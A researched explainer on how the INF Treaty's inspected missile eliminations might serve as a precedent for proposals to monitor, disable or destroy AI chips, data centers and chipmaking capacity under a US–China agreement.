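# The INF Treaty's missile elimination as a precedent for the verified destruction of AI chips and data centers

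## What did the INF Treaty do, and why is it compared with limits on AI computing?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an arms control agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and never to have such missiles again. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. Over the next three years the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from the other side watched. *Milestones*, a State Department history, calls it the first treaty to require the destruction of existing weapons instead of only limiting future ones.

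That feature is why the treaty comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers who think AI is becoming dangerous want the leading AI states to limit, shut down or destroy part of the specialized hardware it depends on. Those states, chiefly the United States and China, distrust each other, and the hardware is expensive and already in use. Under the INF Treaty, two hostile powers permanently took expensive, working weapons out of service, and each could check that the other had done so.

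### How the missiles came to Europe

In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing two older types of missile, the SS-4 and the SS-5, with a new one that NATO called the SS-20. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, a short history printed with the treaty text, describes the SS-20 as an accurate weapon that crews could hide and move quickly. It carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, while the older missiles carried one each, and its range of 5,000 kilometers covered Western Europe.

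NATO had no missile with the range and accuracy of the Soviet SS-20, which made Europeans doubt American promises to defend them. The arms control specialist Rose Gottemoeller explains the reasoning in *Looking Back* (2007). If the Soviet Union struck Western Europe with SS-20s, NATO could respond with short-range weapons that could not reach Soviet territory, or the United States could fire its own long-range missiles and risk a nuclear attack on American soil. Europeans feared that no president would take that risk. American missiles based in Europe and able to hit the Soviet Union would make American retaliation more believable.

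On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers adopted the "dual-track" decision, which linked the deployment of new American missiles to an offer of talks with Moscow (Burr 2009, *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*). The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which rise under rocket power and then fall on their targets, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

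The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders because it would reach its targets so quickly. Its exact flight time was publicly disputed. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, report that Soviet officials and Western peace groups said five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts said 15 to 20. Much of the difference arose because Soviet warning systems could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. In a confidential memo, *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), the CIA estimated that Soviet border sites would first detect the missile eight to ten minutes before impact, and judged that this much warning "essentially is useless". The CIA also wrote that Soviet officials were using their other objections to hide a further one, that the missile was accurate enough to destroy buried command posts. Gorbachev told Lifflander (2012), in *Q&A*, that the deployment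 was "like holding a gun to our head" and that the Soviet missiles that had provoked it were a mistake.

### How the talks reached zero

Formal talks began in late 1981. On 18 November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s, which became known as the zero option. Gottemoeller recounts that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who thought of it, expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, because it would have had to give up missiles already in the field in return for the cancellation of missiles that the Americans had not yet built. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when American deployments began in November 1983.

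The two sides resumed talks in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. The Pershings were in place by then, so the Soviet Union had something to gain from eliminating missiles on both sides. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a worldwide limit of 100 warheads each on such missiles, with none in Europe, but the Soviet side still tied any deal to agreement on long-range weapons and missile defense. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that in April he agreed to include shorter-range missiles and offered more inspection than the Americans were prepared for. The Soviet side also gave up its new SS-23, although it said the missile flew only 400 kilometers, which was below the treaty's threshold.

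In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on both classes of missile, the "double global zero". Richter writes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that agreement became possible only after West German chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap his country's shorter-range Pershings, which the treaty did not cover.

Gottemoeller points out that a total ban, such as the INF Treaty's, is easier to verify than a low ceiling. A single missile found after the deadline proves a violation of a ban, whereas an inspector enforcing a ceiling would also have to know how many others exist.

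### What the treaty covered and how each side checked it

The treaty sorted missiles by range and launcher and ignored what they carried, so it caught conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists what the two countries destroyed:

| | Intermediate range (over 1,000 and up to 5,500 km) | Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 1,846 |
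| United States | 443 ground-launched cruise missiles, 234 Pershing II | 169 Pershing IA | 846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Richter calls this principle reciprocity of results, meaning that the two sides made unequal cuts to reach the same level. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships, or the British and French forces, and each side could remove and keep the nuclear warheads before it destroyed the missiles. Gassert and colleagues put the destroyed missiles at 3 to 4 percent of existing nuclear arsenals.

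The two governments used seven tools to check compliance. Some were inspection rights that, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, unfolded in sequence.

- Data exchange came first: each side declared the numbers, locations and technical features of its missiles, launchers and bases, and updated the figures every six months.
- Baseline inspections, which began on 1 July 1988 and ran for 60 days, sent each side's inspectors to the other's declared sites to confirm those figures.
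- Elimination inspections let each side watch the other destroy its missiles.
- Close-out inspections confirmed that a site had stopped all work with the banned systems.
- Short-notice inspections let each side go back to declared and formerly declared sites, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end.
- Portal monitoring kept up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one missile plant in each country, Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.
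- National technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, watched from outside, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with them or to hide missiles from them.

The two countries finished destroying the missiles in May 1991, and inspections continued until 31 May 2001. By the State Department's count, American teams carried out 851 inspections, and teams from the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the ban had no end date, but the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied.

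### What AI compute is

In the AI debate, "compute" means the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. AI chips perform enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

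Some chips are much faster than others, so a plain count can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore measures chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is its peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI, divided by the rate of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications, so real performance can differ.

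These chips are used both to train AI models and to run them. A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the chips process huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. During inference, which means running a finished model, the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to respond to requests. Training a leading model is one long job that thousands of chips do together, while inference consists of many smaller jobs. Much the same hardware can do both, so an outsider who knows how many chips a company owns still can't tell what the company is doing with them.

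A rough calculation shows why the number of chips runs into the thousands. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations for the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. One H100 at half its rated 8-bit speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so it would need more than 120 years. Two thousand of them would need a little over three weeks if they divided the work perfectly. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers pack them close together in data centers with fast connections, heavy cooling and very large supplies of electricity. Worldwide, AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

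Five companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, design the chips that make up the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. They mostly leave the manufacturing to specialist firms, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Ownership is also concentrated, and Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the four largest owners at the end of 2025. It also estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself.

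The stock of AI chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Why some people want less of it

The most far-reaching demands come from people who fear what future AI could do. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue that developers may soon build systems much smarter than people at every mental task, and that developers are not on track to learn how to control them first. They think human extinction is a plausible result. They also list dangers that do not depend on that argument, including large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, mass surveillance and wars that start because one side fears the other's AI. They expect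 some governments to support a halt for those reasons alone.

Chips matter to this comparison because they are the part of AI development that outsiders are most likely to find. AI progress comes from more computing and better algorithms. An algorithm can be emailed or memorized, but AI chips are expensive physical objects made in a few factories, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would therefore have states locate the chips, gather them at known sites and monitor their use. Destroying the chips would go further, because a state that left the agreement would have to buy or build replacements before it could resume forbidden work. Under monitoring alone, it would still own its chips and could resume almost at once.

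Scher and colleagues concede that under any such limit the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would take losses, and the United States would give up its technological lead. A cap on computing also becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same number of operations.

Another objection is that limits on AI would lock in the lead of the states already ahead. One reply is that those states could give up part of their own hardware before asking others to stay below a limit.

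Whether the missile precedent can help here depends on whether the parties can count the items, verify their destruction and stop their replacement, and whether they will accept the loss. The INF Treaty covered a few thousand large missiles, while AI chips number in the millions and a person can carry one by hand. Inspectors would have to see the destruction and be sure that the chips destroyed were real and working. The parties would have to stop replacement at a time when the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In 1987 each side gave up missiles of its own to get rid of missiles it feared. Those missiles had never earned money, whereas AI data centers have owners and paying customers.

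## Who proposes destroying AI chips, and what would they have states do?

Most proposals to destroy AI chips by agreement are short, and they differ on how many chips to destroy and when. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants states to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests that each side destroy only a fraction of its chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, would let rivals destroy each other's newest data centers if a deal broke down. Scher and colleagues have drafted a far more detailed agreement, which would keep most chips running under inspection.

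### Krueger: remove the chips and the factories

Krueger published his proposal in April 2026, after watching a documentary about AI risk. He thought the film left viewers with two bad choices. Governments could lock AI down, which he took to mean spying on everyone, or they could let it spread and risk terrorists using it to make biological weapons. Krueger instead proposes what he calls systematically dismantling the compute supply chain. AI progress now depends on trillions of dollars of investment in hardware, so he argues that it would stop if governments removed the hardware.

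Krueger would start with the data centers, which he thinks governments can find because they need a lot of power and cooling. He would also shut down much of the work of the few companies able to make more chips. TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and Krueger thinks Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind it, with China's SMIC further back. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the ones used for advanced chips, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. All these firms except SMIC are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so Krueger thinks governments could easily close their plants if they wanted to. He also believes that no single TSMC employee knows enough to reproduce the company's methods. If he is right, a country that wanted to rebuild would need to replace a whole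 organization as well as its machines.

The plan would need a serious international commitment, with ways for each country to check on the others. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in other countries, and he sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead. Governments would buy out the companies. They would also buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at a large markup. Afterward, they might have to monitor former industry workers to make sure they weren't secretly starting again. Krueger considers this far short of mass surveillance.

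He also thinks the plan gets less effective with every year of delay, because more chips exist, more countries learn to make them, and better AI models make any chips the search missed more dangerous. He fears that governments that wait will either drift into ever tighter surveillance or panic after a disaster and bomb data centers, possibly starting a world war.

Krueger doesn't say how workers would destroy a chip, in what order countries would act or what inspectors would get to see. He also doesn't make clear what the ban would cover. He argues that consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much lately. One reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phone and laptop production to continue. Scher and colleagues note that factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, although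 the finished products are easy to tell apart. AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and specialized parts for multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers that make up AI models. A state could therefore stop making AI chips without closing the factory, but it would retain much of its ability to start again.

### Greenblatt: destroy a share

Greenblatt describes a US-China deal to slow AI in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He names neither the fraction nor the level. He is answering the common objection that any such deal would be too hard to verify, and he thinks this one would be fairly easy. He argues that an inspector can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can confirm that a working chip isn't helping to advance AI. He concedes that destroying chips is probably worse than a well-run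 comprehensive deal, which would leave them available for safety research and ordinary business.

The alternative, checking how states use their chips, does look demanding. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an August 2026 post based on a draft by Naci Cankaya, describes one way to check how a rival uses its data center. The post accepts that states could stop the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, by seizing or destroying every chip capable of training AI. It favors checking use because AI, like nuclear power, has benefits as well as dangers.

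Under this scheme, a splitter with no electronics copies the light signals leaving the building on fiber-optic cables. One copy goes to a computer owned by the inspecting country, which calculates a hash of each output, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the output. The computer may send home only the hash, a counter and a signature. Later, the inspectors pick outputs to audit. The operator brings the original request and the model's weights to a sealed area inside the data center, where computers belonging to both sides generate the output again and compare its hash with the recorded one. Only a signed verdict leaves the area, so the inspectors can't steal the model.

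The number of audits is manageable. If a share *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all find no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Three hundred audits without a violation therefore give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic breaks the rules, however large the data center is.

The scheme suits inference better than training. Training produces few separate outputs to audit, and checking part of a training run could require the whole data center to repeat the work from the last saved version of the model. The scheme is also at an early stage and would have to keep working for as long as the agreement lasted. Destruction avoids these problems. Inspectors never need to see the model or its users' data, and nobody has to monitor a chip after it is destroyed.

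Greenblatt's deal still depends on each country knowing roughly how many chips the other has. He thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the total to within 5 percent, which he considers enough for a minimal version. A miscount matters more when the parties destroy a larger share. Because both countries would keep some chips, the deal resembles a ceiling on missiles, which is harder to verify than a total ban like the INF Treaty's. One reader suggested looking to START and New START, treaties that reduced American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without abolishing them.

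Greenblatt doesn't mention limits on making new chips, and without them the effect of destroying existing ones wouldn't last long. If the computing power of the chips sold kept doubling every nine months, the world's factories would produce as much of it in the next nine months as in all the years before. By this rough calculation, they could replace half the world's stock in a little over five months and all of it in nine. A country that can't buy chips freely, such as China under American export controls, would take longer. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning the production of new missiles as well as eliminating the old ones.

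### Kokotajlo: destroy the new data centers if the deal fails

Greenblatt's proposal refers to Kokotajlo's post "Cull the GPUs". In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo described what he calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which would happen only if an agreement collapsed. The idea is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's scenario for a verified US-China slowdown.

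Both countries would keep building data centers during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down they could race much faster than before. In Kokotajlo's example, two countries are one year away from superintelligence in 2029 and agree to slow down. By 2033 they might be only a month away, because they would have more chips and several more years of research. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the data centers that the other has built since the deal. The older ones would survive, leaving both sides with roughly the hardware they started with.

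Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do it and would use both. Designers could make the new chips work only while they receive a code from the rival country. If China stopped sending its code, the new American chips would shut down, and the United States could shut down China's the same way. Engineers might find a way around such a lock, so he also proposes putting the data centers within the rival's reach. The United States might build its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China might build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and he expects the staff to wreck the chips first to keep the rival from getting them.

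The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that Canadians would accept this. Kokotajlo answered that other countries might, in return for money, part ownership or some influence over AI. He wants the destruction to be costly enough that neither side would order it lightly. He also wants it to happen far enough from home that it would be less likely to start a war, though he admits it still could.

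The missile precedent offers little help here. The INF countries destroyed their own missiles, under inspection, while relations were improving. Under Kokotajlo's plan, the destruction would happen after relations had broken down, possibly during a war over Taiwan, and inspectors probably couldn't be there to check serial numbers. The threat might still deter cheating, but each side would have to judge from a distance how many of the other's chips had been destroyed.

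As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would permit attacks on data centers inside another state's territory. These attacks differ from the other proposals because the owner has not agreed to the destruction.

### Scher and colleagues: keep the chips and watch them

The draft by Scher and colleagues would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form its council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinated inspections. They would also keep checking each other independently. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

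To enforce those limits, states would have 120 days to gather every sizable group of AI chips into declared facilities. The threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Owners would keep their property and could still run existing AI models. Inspectors would monitor the sites with cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't verify how an owner was using the chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

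Destruction has a smaller place in this design. Article V, paragraph 7, covers broken, defective, surplus and otherwise decommissioned chips. Inspectors would keep treating them as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction, and owners couldn't destroy them without oversight or sell the parts without permission. Otherwise someone could write off a batch of chips as scrap, repair them and run them in secret. To help prevent this, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price. They leave the methods of destruction to an annex they haven't written.

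A state that wanted to leave the agreement would lose much more. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The paper acknowledges that this would be difficult to enforce, and mentions that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning AI chips at the outset. They accept that keeping the chips shortens breakout time, the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the rules. If states decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, they write, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure, giving others much longer to intervene. They chose monitoring because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use.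 If so, they don't think longer breakout times are "clearly worth the cost" of giving up the useful work AI chips do. They also hope that letting countries use chips would attract them to the agreement, much as access to civilian nuclear technology encourages countries to accept nuclear inspections.

The estimate of a decade or more assumes that the factories are destroyed too. If only the chips were destroyed, a country with working factories could recover much sooner. The estimate also assumes that algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Five years at that rate would cut the requirement by a factor of about 240, so a small number of hidden or leftover chips could become dangerous. States that destroyed their hardware would therefore still need some limit on research.

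The case for monitoring has also weakened since the draft appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues thought that detecting the training of a new model would be much easier than making sure an existing one wasn't doing dangerous work. They would let companies run existing models partly because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies were automating their own jobs first. If models can do AI research, inspectors have to know what the models are working on as well as whether the chips are training or running them. Scher and colleagues also warn that verification might become impossible if AI advances far enough before an agreement begins.

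Monitoring and destruction also share a first step, which is gathering the chips into known sites. An online companion to the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies contains another version of the same treaty article. Its notes describe gathering the chips as the only feasible choice "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles", because the security features of current chips are too weak for remote monitoring. They add that this would make the chips easier to destroy later if a country kept violating the treaty. The INF Treaty's baseline inspections likewise came before elimination. A government undecided about destruction could start by gathering its chips and lose little.

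### Where the draft cites the INF Treaty

Scher and colleagues list historical precedents for each article of their draft, and they refer to the INF Treaty in six places:

- Article III, on the coalition, cites it as a treaty that made each party responsible for carrying out and verifying the agreement.
- Article V, on gathering chips, cites its ban on interfering with national technical means.
- Article VI, on chip factories, cites the portal monitoring of missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.
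- Article VII, on chip use, returns to portal monitoring as a partial model for watching data centers from outside, though the authors think inspectors would need more than that.
- Article X, on intelligence and inspections, cites the rules on national technical means again, together with the treaty's use of inspections resembling the draft's own "challenge inspections" of suspected sites.
- Article XV, on withdrawal, has a footnote that gives the INF Treaty as an example of an agreement of unlimited duration that ended anyway.

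None of these passages concerns the destruction of the missiles. As examples of countries scrapping what they already had, Scher and colleagues instead cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. *If you can’t trust, then verify* likewise uses the missile inspections only as a precedent for checking what leaves a site.

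In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher says such precedents show only that the parts of a treaty are not totally unprecedented, not that a treaty would be easy. The INF elimination procedure could support a similar claim about destroying chips, but none of these authors has worked out how it would apply.

### From switching off to dismantling factories

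The proposals are easier to compare when their options are ordered from easiest to hardest to undo, though this ordering doesn't appear in the proposals.

| Option | What happens | Who raises it | What the owner needs to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | The owner cuts the power and inspectors confirm it | Scher and colleagues, where inspectors can't verify use | Electricity |
| Seal | The chips stay off behind seals that reveal tampering | Scher and colleagues mention nuclear inspectors' seals as a precedent | Electricity, after breaking the seals |
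| Disable | A lock or kill switch stops the chips from working | Kokotajlo; also an option in Scher and colleagues | A way around the lock, or new chips if the damage is permanent |
| Destroy a share | Each side destroys part of its stock | Greenblatt | Nothing for the chips that remain; new chips for the rest |
| Destroy all | Each side destroys its whole stock | Scher and colleagues, as an alternative they rejected | New chips from existing factories |
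| Dismantle the factories | The chips and the means of making them both go | Krueger | New factories, then new chips |

The order reflects how hard it is to bring a given chip back into use, not how much computing remains in use. A country that switched off all its chips would temporarily have no AI computing, while one that destroyed a tenth of them could still use the rest. Switching chips off can take effect quickly, but the other side has to keep checking that they stay off. States could combine the two by switching off all their chips at once and destroying them in batches as inspectors arrived.

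The INF Treaty falls between the last two rows. It eliminated every missile in the banned classes but left the plants at Votkinsk and Magna open. A comparable AI agreement would destroy all chips above some level of performance and let the factories keep making other kinds. Krueger would go further, and Greenblatt would do much less.

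## How were the missiles destroyed, and what did the inspectors see?

The Protocol on Elimination, which was part of the INF Treaty, set the rules for destroying the missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) contains the full text. The protocol's stated aims were to let inspectors identify and count the items the other side was destroying, and to make the destruction thorough enough that nobody could restore them.

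Besides the missiles, the protocol required the two countries to eliminate launchers, transport vehicles, missile canisters and even dummy missiles used for training. In *The INF Treaty*, a 1989 talk, Roland Lajoie put the Soviet total at about 6,000 items. Lajoie was the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that sent out the American inspectors.

Nearly all the missiles and vehicles went to twelve declared sites. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history, lists eight in the Soviet Union, three in the United States and one in West Germany. The two countries had 18 months from June 1988 to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the intermediate-range ones.

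### One SS-20, from its base to the final report

The inventory attached to the treaty lists nine SS-20 missiles and their nine launchers at Postavy, a base in what is now Belarus, and gives the base's map coordinates. The treaty's rules specified how each missile had to be destroyed.

Moscow had to tell Washington at least 30 days before destroying any items how many of each type it would destroy, where, and which base they came from. It also had to name the airport where the American inspectors should land. These messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that kept the governments in constant contact. The Americans then had to send the inspectors' names at least 72 hours before they arrived. The treaty required each side to carry out these inspections, while most others were optional. According to Harahan, neither country could destroy a missile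 unless the other's inspectors were there.

The Soviet Union had to withdraw its SS-20s in whole regiments, with their launchers and support equipment, which Richter says kept the process orderly and made it easier to verify. The journey to the elimination site could take no more than 25 days. Afterward, the Soviet Union had to report the route, including the missiles' location at least once every four days. Soviet crews could remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment before a missile reached the site.

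For most SS-20s that site was Kapustin Yar, a missile test range in southern Russia. Up to 20 American inspectors could attend, and at least two had to speak Russian. They received a schedule on arrival and checked the number and type of items against the advance notice. Just before the destruction, an inspector had to confirm and record what was there.

An SS-20 was hard to inspect because it sat inside a launch canister about 19 meters long. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that inspectors could look in through both open ends and measure the missile's stages with an optical or mechanical device. If the inspectors weren't sure what was inside, the Soviet side had to resolve their doubts.

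The inspectors also had measurements of a real SS-20 for comparison. During the baseline inspections, each side could choose one item of each type at random, usually from a group of at least eight to twelve, and weigh and measure it. Lajoie recalled that Soviet officials first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying the missile would become unstable. They eventually agreed and separated it into its two stages, which the Americans weighed and measured with their own equipment.

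In the summer of 1988, Lajoie led the American team at one of the first eliminations at Kapustin Yar. A rainstorm interrupted the measurements, and several of his inspectors sheltered inside the missile canister. Four years earlier, as an army attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the site.

After the checks, the inspectors moved to a safe distance and the Soviet crew blew up the missile. The crew had to burn, crush, flatten or explode any fuel, nozzles or motor casings that survived. It also had to crush the front section, including the empty reentry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere). The inspectors then went back to the blast site to make sure nothing was left.

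Within two hours of the end of the inspection, the American team leader had to hand over a factual report in English and Russian, with the number of items and any measurements or photographs. The inspectors couldn't take photographs, so they asked their Soviet escorts to take them with American instant cameras that produced two prints. The team leader and one of the escorts signed the report, and each side kept a copy. The missile legally ceased to exist only after Moscow announced the elimination, which it had to do within 48 hours. Richter notes that only the governments, not the inspectors, could judge whether the other side was complying.

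The missile's launcher went to a different site, at Sarny in Ukraine. Workers there removed the equipment that raised and fired the missile, cut that equipment in two, and sawed at least 78 centimeters off the back of the vehicle's chassis. Back at the base, the Soviet Union had to demolish the launcher's garage and dig up or blow up the foundation. It then had to leave the remains visible to American satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited.

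The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s at Kapustin Yar in May 1991. The crew crushed two front sections and, at about four in the afternoon, blew up the last two missiles in front of inspectors, officers and journalists. Captain John Williams, who led the 20 American inspectors, signed the report with a Soviet colonel. Harahan dates the event to 12 May, while the State Department gives 11 May.

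On either date, the Soviet Union had less than a week to spare. The missiles had to be gone 15 days before the three years ended, or by about 17 May on a simple count. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains that the last 15 days were for the American reentry vehicles on West Germany's own Pershings, which the United States would take home and destroy once the American and Soviet missiles were gone. The Soviet Union eliminated its last launchers and transport vehicles at Sarny on 28 May.

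### Burning, sawing and launching

The protocol let both countries destroy their solid-fuel missiles with explosives or by burning. The Soviet Union chose explosives. The United States bolted its Pershing rocket stages to stands and fired the motors until the fuel ran out, a method called static firing. According to Lajoie, the Army considered this the safest and most efficient way. Workers then crushed the empty casings, and the Army buried them on its own land.

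The first static firing took place on 8 September 1988 at the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Texas. Twelve Soviet inspectors examined the rocket stages and watched the preparations. Vice President George Bush stood about 1,500 feet from the motors, according to Farenthold's *A Breakthrough in Arms Control?* (1988). Burning a motor on a stand could also serve as an engine test, so the protocol banned measuring instruments on the stage. An inspector had to check for them and then keep the stage in sight until it burned out.

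At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, workers destroyed cruise missiles by draining the fuel, sawing each missile in half lengthwise and cutting off its wings and tail. Lajoie said crews usually worked around the clock for 48 hours over a weekend while Soviet inspectors watched, then prepared the next batch after the inspectors went home.

The old Soviet SS-4s and SS-5s ran on liquid fuel, so workers cut their empty tanks in half and sawed off the engine nozzles. For nozzles, wings and many launcher parts, the protocol required cuts "at locations that are not assembly joints". Anyone who wanted to reuse a part would therefore have to repair the metal itself rather than bolt the pieces back together.

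During its first six months, the treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, in the east of the country, and American inspectors watched every launch. The crews had to fire the missiles at least six hours apart and ignite every stage. They could collect only the flight data needed for safety, and they couldn't use the missiles as targets for testing interceptors. These limits made the launches much less useful as weapons tests.

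All 72 missiles took off on schedule, and a Soviet officer told Lajoie that this was the "natural" death of a missile. The United States launched none of its own because of the cost and complexity.

The table below combines the totals, sites and dates in Harahan's history with the methods in the protocol.

| Missile | Number | Main method | Site | Last elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | | | | |
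| SS-20 | 654 | Explosion; 72 launched | Kapustin Yar; Chita and Kansk for launches | May 1991 |
| SS-12 | 718 | Explosion | Saryozek | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Explosion | Saryozek | 27 October 1989 |
| SS-4 | 149 | Cutting | Lesnaya | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | 6 | Cutting | Lesnaya | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 | Cutting | Jelgava | 1988–89 |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Pershing II | 234 | Static firing, then crushing | Longhorn and Pueblo | 6 May 1991 |
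| Pershing IA | 169 | Static firing, then crushing | Longhorn | 6 July 1989 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | Sawing | Davis-Monthan | 1 May 1991 |

The protocol let each country put up to 15 missiles on permanent display instead of destroying them, provided it removed their fuel and let the other side inspect them. A photograph in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* shows an SS-20 and a Pershing II at the Smithsonian's Air and Space Museum in Washington. If a country lost a missile or destroyed one by accident, it had to report the circumstances within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site.

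### How fast the work went

The Soviet Union had to destroy more than 900 shorter-range missiles in the first 18 months, so its crews started quickly. By the end of August 1988, they were working at seven of their eight sites. They finished destroying the shorter-range missiles about a month before the deadline, and the Americans finished theirs almost five months early.

From the first Soviet elimination on 22 July 1988 to the last in May 1991, the two countries destroyed an average of between two and three missiles a day. The On-Site Inspection Agency sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet eliminations, roughly one for every 14 Soviet missiles, although the teams also had launchers and other equipment to check. The Soviet Union sent 29 teams to the Longhorn plant alone.

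The treaty also tried to keep either side from gaining an advantage while the missiles were being eliminated. The interim limit was set in warheads rather than missiles, because a Pershing II carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three. By the end of the 29th month, each side could have deployed launchers for intermediate-range missiles carrying no more than 171 warheads in total. Harahan notes that this meant 57 SS-20s for the Soviet Union.

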